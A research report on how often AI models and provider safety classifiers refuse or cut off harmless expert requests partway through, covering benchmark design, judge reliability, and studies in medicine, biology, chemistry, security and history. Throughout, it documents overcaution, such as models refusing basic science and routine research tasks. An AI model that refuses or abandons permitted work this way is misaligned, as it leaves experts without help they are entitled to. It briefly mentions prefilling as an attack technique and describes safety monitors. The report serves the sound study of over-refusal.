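The exact quotation is the most useful part because software can search for it in the reply, count the tokens before it, and reject the judgment if the quotation is missing. Two AI annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, applied the rubric to 766 replies. They agreed on how the reply was built in 93.7% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is encouraging, but both annotators come from the same company and may make the same mistakes, and no reply was longer than 128 tokens.

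For long technical answers, the judge should also record why the model declined, so that limits on its abilities don't count as safety stops. When a monitor cuts an answer off, there may be nothing to quote, so the stopping point has to come from the log. The judge should also note whether the answer resumes after the decline, since some models decline one part of a task and finish the rest. A checklist drawn from the reference answer would record what the user received more precisely than "part of it".

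### One chemistry task from start to finish

Suppose a chemist at a water company asks for a complete procedure for measuring traces of organophosphate pesticides in drinking water. These pesticides act on the same enzyme as nerve agents, so a good answer shares some vocabulary with a dangerous one. The reference answer has 3,000 tokens in seven parts: why small amounts matter, sampling, extraction, the measuring instrument, calibration, quality checks and reporting. Two analytical chemists and a toxicologist certify it as harmless. The matched harmful task is to explain how someone could contaminate a water supply without being detected by the same measurements. The evaluator keeps the text of the harmful task private.

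The model attempts the harmless task ten times with a budget of 8,000 tokens. These results are invented:

| Attempts | What the log and the judges record | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Normal end, all seven parts present | Complete |
| 1 | Refusal stop reason, no tokens written | Refusal before any text |
| 1 | Refusal stop reason at token 420, during the part on why small amounts matter | Unwarranted stop by a monitor |
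| 1 | Normal stop reason, but the model writes "I can't provide steps for concentrating" at token 900, after two parts, and ends there | Unwarranted stop by the model |
| 1 | Normal end, but the calibration part is missing without explanation | Related case, not a stop |

The ten attempts include two unwarranted stops. Searching for refusal phrases at the start of the replies would have missed both, as well as the empty reply. Checking only the stop reasons would have caught the monitor's stop but not the model's own. The model stopped in the extraction part, where the chemist has to concentrate the traces before measuring them.

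The evaluator then runs the harmful version. If the system declines it every time, the two stops may be a side effect of a working safeguard. If the system answers it in eight of ten attempts, it is interrupting the chemist while giving the public little protection.

### Continuing from a partial answer

When a model refuses a task at the outset, an ordinary attempt can't show whether it would have stopped midway. A further test can isolate mid-answer course-correction by starting the model partway through the answer.

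In *Course-Correction*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models the opening of a harmful answer, marked it as the model's own text, and observed whether the model changed course. The test proposed here applies this method to certified harmless answers, where any course-correction is a mistake. The evaluator cuts each answer at the sentence ends nearest to 10%, 50% and 90% of its length, and lets the model continue many times from each cut. Running the same test on harmful answers, as a control, would show whether the model can still change course when it should.

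The reference answer about pesticides would be cut at about 300, 1,500 and 2,700 tokens. Comparing how often the model breaks off before the end would be misleading, because later cuts leave fewer tokens in which it could stop. If the model had a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping at each token, it would break off in about 24% of continuations from the first cut, 14% from the second and 3% from the third. The evaluator should compare stop rates over the same number of tokens after each cut, such as the next 300. *Any-Depth Alignment* used a window of 50 tokens to test whether models would abandon harmful answers. That may be too short here, because the passage that prompts a stop could be a paragraph further on.

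Three cuts make tasks comparable, but they can miss the place where the model tends to stop. In this example, none of the 300-token windows covers the start of the extraction part, where the model declined in the ordinary run. The evaluator should therefore add a cut just before any place where an ordinary attempt broke off. Suppose the model breaks off in 7 of 20 continuations from the added cut at token 850, and in at most one of 20 from each of the other cuts. That suggests the extraction part is responsible, but its depth in the answer might matter too. To check, the evaluator can move the extraction part to the end of the reference answer and repeat the test. If the model now breaks off at the new location instead, the content of the passage matters more than its depth.

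Who writes the partial answer also affects the result. A specialist's prose may differ from the model's own and make the model behave unusually. Using part of an answer that the model once completed avoids this, but probably gives too low a rate of stops, because the model has already written that answer without stopping. It would be sensible to use both kinds and report their results separately.

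The test is easiest to run on open models, because the evaluator controls all the model's input and can leave out any separate monitor. Every stop then comes from the model itself. Hosted services may not let users write the start of the model's answer, since attackers use this technique to get harmful answers. For the same reason, a developer may have trained a model to be more likely to break off answers that someone else started, in which case the test would overstate how often the model breaks off in normal use.

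### Judges and experts make mistakes

The evaluator has to check the judge model against human judgments on answers from the benchmark itself, because a judge that does well on a public test may do badly on ten-page chemistry answers. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges that label material as safe or unsafe. On XSTest, their accuracy ranged from 67% to 98%. Llama-3-70B scored 84% with a simple prompt and 96% with one that asked it to reason. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B scored 98% on XSTest but only 57% on BeaverTails, another safety dataset.

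Judge models can fail on long answers. In one experiment by Weidener and colleagues, one judge model labelled 58.1% of replies "non-responsive", compared with 17.3% and 10.5% for the other two judges. The researchers read the replies and found long technical answers, so they attributed the labels to a failure of the judge. They then left "non-responsive" out of their definition of refusal for that experiment. Without that check, the benchmark would have reported refusals that never happened.

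When three judges gave a reply three different labels in their main experiment, Weidener and colleagues used the most restrictive one. This rule can hide disagreement about whether the model refused at all. The three most restrictive levels on the five-level scale are indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-response, so the final label in a three-way split is always one of those, even if another judge saw full compliance. Weidener and colleagues flagged 257 such splits. They report that the final label was some form of refusal or non-response in 256 of them, and conclude that the judges had disagreed only about the type of refusal. That result follows almost entirely from the rule, so it doesn't show that the judges agreed on whether the model had refused.

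Because unwarranted stops are rare, false reports can make up a large share of the stops a judge reports. If 10 of 1,000 answers break off and the judge wrongly reports a stop in 1% of the others, about half of the reported stops are false. People can catch these errors by reading only the 20 or so reported stops. They should also read a random sample of the answers that the judge called complete, to estimate how many stops it missed.

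Experts also disagree about what is harmless. In Suleymanov and colleagues' study, three people labeled responses to attacks under a written safety policy, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.786. Specialists who judge dual-use chemistry without a shared policy may agree less. Requiring a unanimous panel would help keep harmful tasks out of the benchmark, but it would also exclude many harmless ones. If each of three experts independently accepts a harmless task 90% of the time, the panel rejects 27% of the harmless tasks. Those are probably the tasks closest to the boundary, where systems are most likely to stop, so the benchmark would underestimate the rate of unwarranted stops. A better plan is to keep the contested tasks in a separate set, with the experts' votes attached, and report results for both sets.

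### Once the test is public

A public benchmark becomes less useful as developers train on it, deliberately or by accident. Zou and colleagues, for example, included XSTest in the training data for circuit breakers. Jordan's screening found low refusal rates on XSTest, but it can't show whether models have become better at recognising harmless requests in general or have only become familiar with these 250.

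Evaluators can guard against models learning the test by publishing some of the tasks and keeping a comparable set private. If a new model does much better on the public tasks, it has probably learned them. Weidener and colleagues withhold the text of their control prompts but publish a *hash* of each, a short code calculated from the text. The code doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later receives the prompts can use it to confirm that nobody has altered them. This method suits harmful tasks especially well, since publishing them could do harm.

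Private tasks don't stay private forever, because testing a hosted model means sending them to its provider, which may keep them. Specialists therefore need to write new tasks regularly, and evaluators should run each new set alongside the old one for one round of testing. Otherwise they can't tell whether a lower rate of unwarranted stops comes from better models or easier tasks.

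## How often are answers stopped in medicine, biology, chemistry, security and history?

Refusal rates for legitimate expert requests range from zero to 99%, depending on the model, the field and the test. Nearly all of these figures count refusals before any output together with answers that stopped partway. The exception is a chemistry test from August 2026, in which up to 32% of Claude Fable 5's replies about harmless molecules gave some of the chemistry and then stopped.

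The main study in each field tested models that their developers have since replaced, and none of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Providers also change the safeguards around a model after its release, so each rate applies to a model as it was when tested.

### Medicine

In a July 2026 study, Okonkwo and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 eight sets of medical questions, with one attempt per question. No panel checked whether the questions were harmless, but they come from exams, research abstracts, medical images and patient cases, which students and doctors routinely work with.

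| Question set | Material | Refused | Accuracy, refusals counted as wrong | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US licensing exam | 222 of 1,273 (17.4%) | 79.7% | 96.6% |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) | 65.0% | 81.3% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exams | 305 of 2,450 (12.4%) | 57.7% | 66.1% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams | 32 of 400 (8.0%) | About 74% | 80.2% |
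| PathVQA | Microscope images of tissue | 71 of 171 (41.5%) | About 17% | 29.3% |
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,115 of 1,122 (99.4%) | 0.4% | 4 of 6 |
| VQA-RAD | Radiology images | None of 179 | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| SLAKE | Radiology images | None of 250 | 49.2% | 49.2% |

The paper's range of refusal rates, 8.0% to 99.4%, excludes the two radiology sets. Fable 5 apparently refused no questions in those two sets, since the other six account for all 1,945 refusals in the study. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text set.

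Counting refusals as wrong answers makes Fable 5 look worse at medicine than its predecessors. On MedQA it scored 79.7%, against 95.0% for Opus 4.8 and 96.0% for GPT-5, but it was right on 96.6% of the questions it answered. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats the other models on the questions it answers. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the other models' scores cover every question and Fable 5's covers only the ones it answered. This probably doesn't give Fable 5 an advantage on MedQA. It missed 258 questions there, mostly by refusing, and all three other models got 215 of those right, so most of the refused questions were easy. On the MedXpertQA text questions, all three were right on only 13% of the questions Fable 5 missed, so the ones it refused may have been harder. Scoring every model on only the questions Fable 5 answered would show whether the conclusion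 holds.

The refusals were concentrated in basic science. MedQA separates Step 1 of the licensing exam, which covers the science students learn before clinical training, from the later steps. Step 1 questions made up 92.3% of the refusals but only 45.1% of the answered questions. Those shares imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of Step 1 questions and 3% of the others. On the image version of MedXpertQA, which has its own subject labels, the refusal rates were about 29% for basic-science questions and 4% for the rest. Many of the basic-science questions describe a patient but test knowledge of a mechanism, such as the structure of an antibody or the way a drug acts on a receptor. The pharmacology student's question about nerve-agent antidotes is of this kind.

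RareBench supplies a list of a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten most likely diagnoses. Fable 5 refused nearly every case, always with a refusal stop reason and an empty reply. Okonkwo and colleagues tested five explanations:

| Possible cause | Comparison | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Features linked to early death | Cases with and without them | 100.0% and 98.6% |
| Mechanism rather than symptoms | Cases dominated by each | 100.0% and 99.4% |
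| The prompt's clinical role | The 1,115 refused cases, rerun with neutral wording | 90.7% |
| Length of the symptom list | 2 answered and 23 refused cases from a trial of the neutral wording | Average of 15.0 and 12.6 symptoms |
| Area of disease | Four collections that supplied the cases | 48.8% to 99.7% |

Only the area of disease made much difference to the refusal rate. The rate was highest for a collection of mostly severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, and lowest for one in which the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases of adults. The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but the counts behind them add up to 1,011 refusals in 1,115 cases, which are the totals for the rerun with neutral wording. The area of disease therefore predicts which previously refused cases the model answered under the neutral wording. Under the original wording, the model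 refused almost every case regardless of the disease.

The evidence against some of the other explanations is weaker than the paper suggests. A comparison based on two answered cases can't rule out an effect of list length. When the model refuses 99% of cases, no other feature of a case can make much difference to the refusal rate. Even the disease didn't fully determine the outcome, since the model answered two cases of Marfan syndrome and refused a third. With one attempt per case, that difference could be chance.

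Fable 5 answered 104 cases in the rerun, and its first diagnosis was right in 39.4% of them. The other models' first diagnoses were right in 20.9 to 27.7% of the full set. This suggests that a lack of ability did not cause the stopped answers, though the 104 cases may have been easier than average.

Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's biology classifier had gone beyond its stated purpose or another safeguard was responsible. A company statement from June points to the classifier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the technology site The Verge, quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic had to block most questions about biological research to release the model safely. In those tests, Fable 5 declined to explain cell membranes, mitochondria, the causes of hay fever and how asthma drugs work. Opus 4.8 then answered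 nearly all the declined questions. All these results predate August 2026, when Anthropic revised the safeguards and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks.

The medical study has little data on answers stopped partway through. The only possible cases it reports are the 39 partial replies to MedXpertQA's text questions, discussed earlier. It doesn't separate empty from partial replies for MedQA, PubMedQA or the image sets.

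Other companies' models refused medical questions much less often in *HealMed* (August 2026), which asked 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, GPT-5.4 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03% and Gemini-3-Flash none. GPT-4o's refusals were mostly in Swahili and Zulu, so a test in English alone would have missed most of them. *HealMed* counts a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information, so these figures would not include an answer that broke off after a useful paragraph.

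### Biology

Biologists also use models as *agents*, which work through a task in many steps, reading files and running software. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that lets a model use tools. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3.

A team of 14 specialists adapted 61 routine tasks from published research. In one, a user asks for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, a step in developing antivenom. The specialists also invented 46 tasks with a hidden hazard. In one, a user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that the protein is a toxin. Each combination of model and harness attempted every task three times.

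The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with a concealed hazard. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. This is partly because the test's routine tasks contain terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the specialists kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous ones. The result is good evidence that safeguards respond to wording and miss dangers hidden in data. It doesn't show that they would refuse honest research more often than an open request for a weapon.

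Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the surface text alone triggers both kinds of refusal. A simpler explanation is that some providers are stricter than others about everything.

It is also debatable how many of the routine refusals were mistakes. The tasks come from published studies, so other biologists would probably accept most of them. But Wintermute and colleagues caution that these are not "perfectly safe" tasks that an ideal agent should never refuse. A provider could reasonably set stricter limits for anonymous users than a journal sets for its authors.

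Most refusals came from the provider's filter. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%. The model could decline only the runs that the filter had not blocked, and it declined about 7% of those.

The 40% and the 4% could each include both refusals at the outset and stops partway through. The paper describes the filters as acting before the agent reasons, but the researchers identified blocks by searching the record of the whole run for a provider's refusal message or stop reason. An agent calls the model many times during a task, and a filter could block a later call as well as the first. A model's own refusal could also come in its first sentence. Because the paper doesn't report how far the runs got, the share of GPT-5.5's routine runs that ended partway could be anywhere from zero to 44%.

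The instructions also made a difference, evidently because telling a model to look for danger can make it find danger in ordinary research. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to judge whether a task raised a biosecurity concern instead of carrying it out. With one harness, GPT-5.5's filter again blocked 40% of the routine tasks, but the model itself now refused 20%.

Direct questions produce much lower rates. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, July 2026) gave 52 models 144 benign biology questions, ten times each. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the benchmark's prompts, and each prompt needed unanimous approval over three rounds of review. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered the fewest, at 76.3% and 78.7%. Their refusals clustered around topics close to dangerous material, such as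 biosafety and virology.

GPT-5.5 was among the models that answered about 98% or more of these questions, but it or its filter refused 44% of the routine agent tasks. The type of task can therefore matter as much as the model. Most *BioTIER* questions are short and conceptual, while the agent tasks, like the protein-design prompts in RefusalBench, ask for practical laboratory or design work.

When a reply stops partway through, *BioTIER* counts it as a refusal if the provider's stop reason marks it as one, no matter how much text came before. If the model itself declines after giving a substantive part of the answer, *BioTIER* counts the reply as an answer. A service that relies on a streaming monitor may therefore appear to refuse more often than one whose model stops by itself, even if users lose just as much of the answer.

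Marshall and colleagues ran the same benchmark on Gemini 3.1 Pro in May and again in July. None of the model's refusals came from the provider's layer in May, but almost all did in July. Its refusal rate on high-risk requests rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answer rate on the benign questions changed by no more than about two percentage points.

The most recent biology figures come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, which used the same benign questions. The Beam model answered 97.2% of them, and the 12 comparison models answered between 97.7% and 100%. These results are encouraging for short questions but don't cover long tasks.

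Claude Fable 5 seems to have been much stricter at launch. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. In a broad test by another firm, Artificial Analysis, the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on only about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. This is another case where an average across fields can hide a much higher rate in one of them.

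### Chemistry

In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) counted stops during the answer separately. They work at Onepot AI, which automates laboratory chemistry, and published their results in August. In one part of the benchmark, they asked 11 models how to make 282 molecules. They classed 50 of these as benign, and the others ranged from substances banned in sport to chemical weapons. They presented each molecule in four ways: by common name, by registry number, and in SMILES and InChI, two text codes for chemical structures.

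In the study, a reply counts as a *partial disclosure* if it reveals relevant chemistry before the model refuses or the provider cuts it off. For a benign molecule, a partial disclosure is very close to an unwarranted stop. A *clean refusal* reveals no relevant chemistry. The published clean refusal rate leaves partial disclosures out of its denominator, so it can't be added to the partial disclosure rate. The table converts both rates into approximate shares of all replies in which the model had correctly identified a benign molecule. The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

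| Model | Reasoning effort | Clean refusal | Began, then stopped | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Low | 18% | 32% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Medium | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5 | High | 37% | 5% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | Low | 2% | 21% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 4% | 9% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 6% | 11% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 8% | 4% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 6% | 0% | 94% |
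| Muse Spark 1.1 | High | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | All three | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At low effort, Fable 5 stopped partway in 32% of these replies, or about 39% of the answers it had begun. At the same setting, GPT-5.5 almost never refused a request about a benign molecule outright, but about a fifth of its answers stopped partway. A test that checked only for refusals at the start would have missed these and given it a nearly perfect score.

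With more reasoning, Fable 5 failed to finish answers almost as often, but the failures tended to come earlier. Between low and high effort, the share of unfinished requests fell only from 50% to 42%, while stops partway through fell from 32% to 5%. The model probably reaches a refusal during its reasoning, before the visible answer starts. A monitor that reads the reasoning could also have ended some replies before any visible text. The study can't distinguish these causes because it counts the model's own refusals and the provider's cut-offs together. The same shift occurred with the controlled substances, where Fable 5's partial disclosures fell from 11% to 2%.

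The sample is small, with at most 200 replies from four presentations of each of 50 molecules, and the four replies for one molecule are probably similar. If they provided only 50 independent results, the 95% interval would be about 21% to 46% for the 32% figure and about 2% to 15% for the 5% figure, so the fall would still be hard to explain by chance. A more serious limitation is that "relevant chemistry" includes general concepts, so some partial disclosures may be refusals with an informative first sentence, which would give a chemist little of what they asked for.

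Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, refused about 95% of benign molecules presented as SMILES. It also refused nearly all the harmful ones, so its caution did little to separate the two. Wang and colleagues summarise this with an alignment index:

A = √(*c* · *q*)

Here *c* is the share of benign requests that the model answers, and *q* is the share of harmful requests that it refuses. Muse Spark's *q* is almost 1 and its *c* is about 0.05, which gives an index of about 23%. GPT-5.5 has the highest index, at about 85%, followed by Fable 5 at about 84%. But the index doesn't count partial disclosures, so abandoning a benign answer halfway doesn't lower a model's score. A benchmark of unwarranted stops could use the same formula only if it counted abandoned answers as failures.

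Muse Spark seems to refuse requests for instructions on making molecules more than chemistry questions in general. On another part of the benchmark, with 800 questions about basic properties such as a molecule's weight or number of rings, it scored over 92% at high effort. Fable 5 refused 38 of those 800 questions at low effort, 60 at medium and 75 at high (4.8% to 9.4%). Most of the refused questions were about *biologics*, large drug molecules of biological origin. Wang and colleagues also scored Fable 5 with Claude Opus 5 answering the questions it refused, which raised accuracy on biologics at high effort from 60% to 95%. Counting the rings in a drug molecule is harmless, so these refusals are among the clearest mistakes in any of the studies. The paper doesn't report whether Fable 5 refused before starting an answer or partway through.

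### Security

People who defend computer systems have to discuss attacks, so their requests often resemble those of attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, published in March, analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The three models date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%. The rate depended strongly on the task:

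| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Some of these differences may come from how the researchers detected refusals. Their software flagged any reply that contained a listed phrase, such as "potentially malicious" or "could be used for". A complete and helpful answer about malware may well describe a file as potentially malicious, while an answer about reading logs is less likely to. Three of the researchers checked 200 replies and found refusals in 35% of them, whereas the software had flagged 50%. Campbell and colleagues therefore describe their rates as upper bounds. They also describe the 200 replies as a random sample, but the overall rate was only 12.2%, so a random sample should have contained far fewer flagged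 replies. The check therefore shows that the software flags too many replies, but it can't be used to correct the rates reliably.

The study treats every request as legitimate because all of them came from a sanctioned competition. No expert panel reviewed the requests individually, and some are less clearly defensive than others. One request, meant for training competitors, is for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network. A security teacher might approve that request, but someone else could use the tool to break into a network.

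The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of 11 terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest. The same detection problem affects this comparison, since answers to questions about exploits are more likely to include a warning. The percentages also imply that only about 120 requests contained any of these terms, and that nearly nine in ten refused requests contained none.

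Campbell and colleagues found that the overall meaning of a request predicted whether the models would refuse it better than the listed words and claims of authorisation did. They trained classifiers to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used an *embedding*, a list of numbers representing the meaning of the whole request, scored 0.827. One that used only the words and claims scored 0.572. This fits the earlier account of refusal triggers.

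Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help. The model refused 21.8% of requests with phrases such as "blue team" (a term for defenders) and 11.6% of the rest. The phrases may not have caused the difference, because people may add them when a request is already sensitive. To test this, the researchers resubmitted the refused requests without the claims of authorisation, and the refusal rate for the group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But a model may also answer an identical request on the second attempt, and the paper doesn't report a rerun of the original wording. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for requests with both a listed word and a claim of authorisation, appears to represent 5 of 10 requests.

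The software searched the whole reply, so it could catch a refusal in the final paragraph, but it didn't record where the phrase appeared. It also combined outright refusals with vague answers. The 12.2% therefore includes an unknown number of answers that stopped partway through.

These models are too old for their rates to describe current ones. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, June 2026) found that six of eight more recent models almost never refused offensive tasks against web systems. Those tasks warranted refusal, so the study doesn't measure mistaken refusals. But a model that readily helps with attacks probably doesn't refuse many defenders.

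By contrast, safeguards on the most capable models have become more likely to flag benign requests. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026, it acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new classifier would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

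### History

None of the available studies measures how often models break off harmless historical explanations. This gap is significant because historians need explanations of massacres, weapons programmes and terrorism, and these answers are often long.

XSTest comes closest to measuring refusals of ordinary historical questions, since 25 of its 250 harmless prompts are about historical events. The strictest model in Jordan's tests refused seven prompts in total, so it answered at least 18 of the 25 historical ones, and probably more. However, these are short factual questions that a model can answer in a few sentences. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) uses Wikipedia articles to generate new harmless prompts with alarming wording, a method that could supply more historical questions.

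Models refused much more often when working with personal testimony. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (April 2026) tested whether models, including small versions of Llama, could identify themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. On average, the models refused 44% of the requests, although the prompts stated that the work was research. When refusing, they mostly cited graphic descriptions of violence. Strong language also made refusals more likely, and one racial slur almost guaranteed a refusal even when the speaker was not using it as an insult. Oral historians who work with accounts of war could encounter the same refusals. But this study is social science based on present-day interviews, and small models may behave differently from leading ones.

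Studies of models' historical knowledge tend to measure accuracy. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) examined answers about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine and found that about 70% of ChatGPT's and Bard's answers to general questions about the Holocaust, asked in English, were accurate. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) grades each answer as a pass or a fail, and leaving out essential facts is grounds for failure. An answer that broke off before naming the perpetrators would therefore get the same grade as one that deliberately played down the crime. Such a test could measure how often history answers are stopped if it added a third outcome for refusals and recorded where each refusal began.

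The chemical and biological safeguards may affect historians more than general caution about violence does, because an account of gas warfare in the First World War shares much of its vocabulary with a request for help making a chemical weapon. Fable 5 answered a question about chlorine as a chemical weapon in the tests that 凤凰网 describes, but one answer doesn't show whether it would finish a ten-page account.

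### The fields compared

The models, tasks and definitions differ between the rates below, so the rates cannot be used to compare the fields. The last column shows which rates count answers that stopped after output began.

| Field | Study and date | Models | Basis for treating tasks as harmless | Refusal layer | Share refused | Stops after output began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Okonkwo and colleagues, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Exams and patient cases, no panel | Apparently the provider's block in most cases | 0 to 99.4% | Possibly 39 replies in one set, otherwise not separated |
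| Medicine | *HealMed*, August 2026 | GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and two others | Medical questions | Not separated | 0 to 0.44% | Left out if the reply had useful content |
| Biology | Wintermute and colleagues, July 2026 | 16 combinations of model and harness | Adapted from published research | Mostly the provider's filter | 7 to 74% | Not separated |
| Biology | Marshall and colleagues, July 2026 | 52 models | Approved by specialists | Provider or model | 0 to 23.7% | Not separated |
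| Biology | *Beam Model Technical Report*, November 2026 | Beam | Same questions as the row above | Provider or model | 2.8% | Not separated |
| Chemistry | Wang and colleagues, August 2026 | 11 models | Classed as benign by the researchers | Provider or model, not separated | 0 to 96% clean refusals | **Yes: 0 to 32%** |
| Security | Campbell and colleagues, March 2026 | Three models from 2024 | Sanctioned competition | Not recorded | 12.2% overall, 0 to 43.8% by task | Not separated |
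| History | XSTest in Jordan's tests, August 2026 | Six models | Written as safe prompts | Model | At most 7 of 250, all subjects | Not separated |
| Closest to history | *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, April 2026 | Small Llama models and others | The researchers' own interview study | Not separated | 44% on average | Not separated |

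## What does a stopped answer cost an expert user?

An expert usually loses more time than money when an answer stops partway. The charge for a partial answer is often a few cents, but an automated task that breaks off unnoticed can waste hours. The expert may also end up with a weaker answer from another model, or a procedure without its final steps. Nobody seems to have measured these losses for harmless expert work, so the evidence is indirect and comes from providers' documentation, a user study of refusals, and news reports.

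### The bill for half an answer

When a classifier stops an answer midway, Anthropic charges its normal rates for the input and for the text already streamed. If the refusal comes before any output, Anthropic charges for the input when the subject is biology, the development of competing AI models or attempts to extract a model's reasoning. It charges nothing when the subject is computer security or another kind of harm. In June 2026, Anthropic didn't charge for any refusals before output, so biologists now pay for some refusals that used to be free.

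The company introduced the charge to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and applies it only in categories where it measures few false positives. But if few customers ask about biology, a small number of false positives can still mean a high rate among biologists.

Microsoft charges for every request its service processes, even if a content filter then blocks it. For a streamed answer, the customer pays for the prompt and everything the model wrote before the filter acted, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. By default, the service holds back each chunk of text until the filter has checked it, so a customer may pay for text that never appeared. Google charges only for requests that return a success code, according to Google's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. A customer would therefore pay for a stopped answer if it arrives as a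 successful reply.

The charge for a single stopped answer is small. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, from September 2026, gives the price of Claude Fable 5.1 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If a toxicologist's question has 1,000 tokens and the answer stops after 1,500, the charge is 8.5 cents. An agent that has read 200,000 tokens and written 20,000 has cost $3, before any discounts.

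Retrying on another model can add to the bill. Providers save money on long conversations by storing the part that a model has already processed, which is called *prompt caching*. Each model needs its own stored copy, so a second model has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for this extra cost. Anthropic's automatic retry tools usually apply the refund, but developers who write their own retries must claim it within five minutes of the refusal. With some settings, a retry also repeats tool work that the first attempt had completed, such as web searches, and charges for it again.

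### Explanations and resets

Users don't always learn why an answer stopped. In September 2025, Anthropic sent no message with a streaming refusal and left developers to write their own. It now sends a category and a short explanation, although both can be empty, and the developer decides whether to show them. The documentation's example explanation is that the request "could enable cyber harm". An engineer who saw this would know which policy was involved, but not which passage caused the stop.

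OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises users to try again with a narrower request that leaves out exploit details or laboratory procedures their purpose doesn't require. This may work for a student who wants the general idea, but a chemist who asked for a procedure needs those details. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks a clearly harmless request, the user can send its support team the exact message, the time and a description of the task.

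The conversation may also become unusable. After a streaming refusal, Anthropic requires developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or to clear the history. Otherwise the system will keep refusing, probably because the classifier checks the earlier turns again with each new message. Removing one turn loses little, but Anthropic's sample code clears the whole history, and an application that copied it would discard an hour of case notes along with the question that triggered the refusal.

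According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution*, one of the company's monitors permanently ends a conversation when an agent may have seriously misinterpreted its instructions. The monitor responds to the agent's behaviour rather than to a dangerous subject, but the user would still lose the conversation if the alarm were false.

Repeated false alarms can also cut off an expert's access to the model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the company's safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security work, and that OpenAI may temporarily suspend access if suspicious activity passes a threshold. The suspension can cover a whole organisation if its software doesn't identify individual users, so one researcher's false alarms could stop colleagues' unrelated work. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes blocks on individual users after what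 the company considers a high-confidence violation. OpenAI can't currently reverse these blocks.

If OpenAI suspects a violation, it may also hold back the stream until it finishes further checks. An honest user then waits longer and may get nothing, but doesn't start working from an answer that later breaks off.

### How much time does a stop waste?

A simple formula gives the expected loss of time:

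expected loss = *P* × (*s* + *n* + *r*)

Here *P* is the chance that the system stops the answer, *s* is the time already spent, *n* is the time to notice the stop, and *r* is the time to recover. The table compares a short question with a long automated task, using the stop hazard from the earlier example, 1 in 100,000 per token, for both. All the inputs are assumptions.

| | Short question | Long automated task |
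|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the full answer | 500 | 20,000 |
| Chance of a stop | 0.5% | 18% |
| Time already spent | 1 minute | 60 minutes |
| Time to notice | None | 30 minutes |
| Time to recover | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
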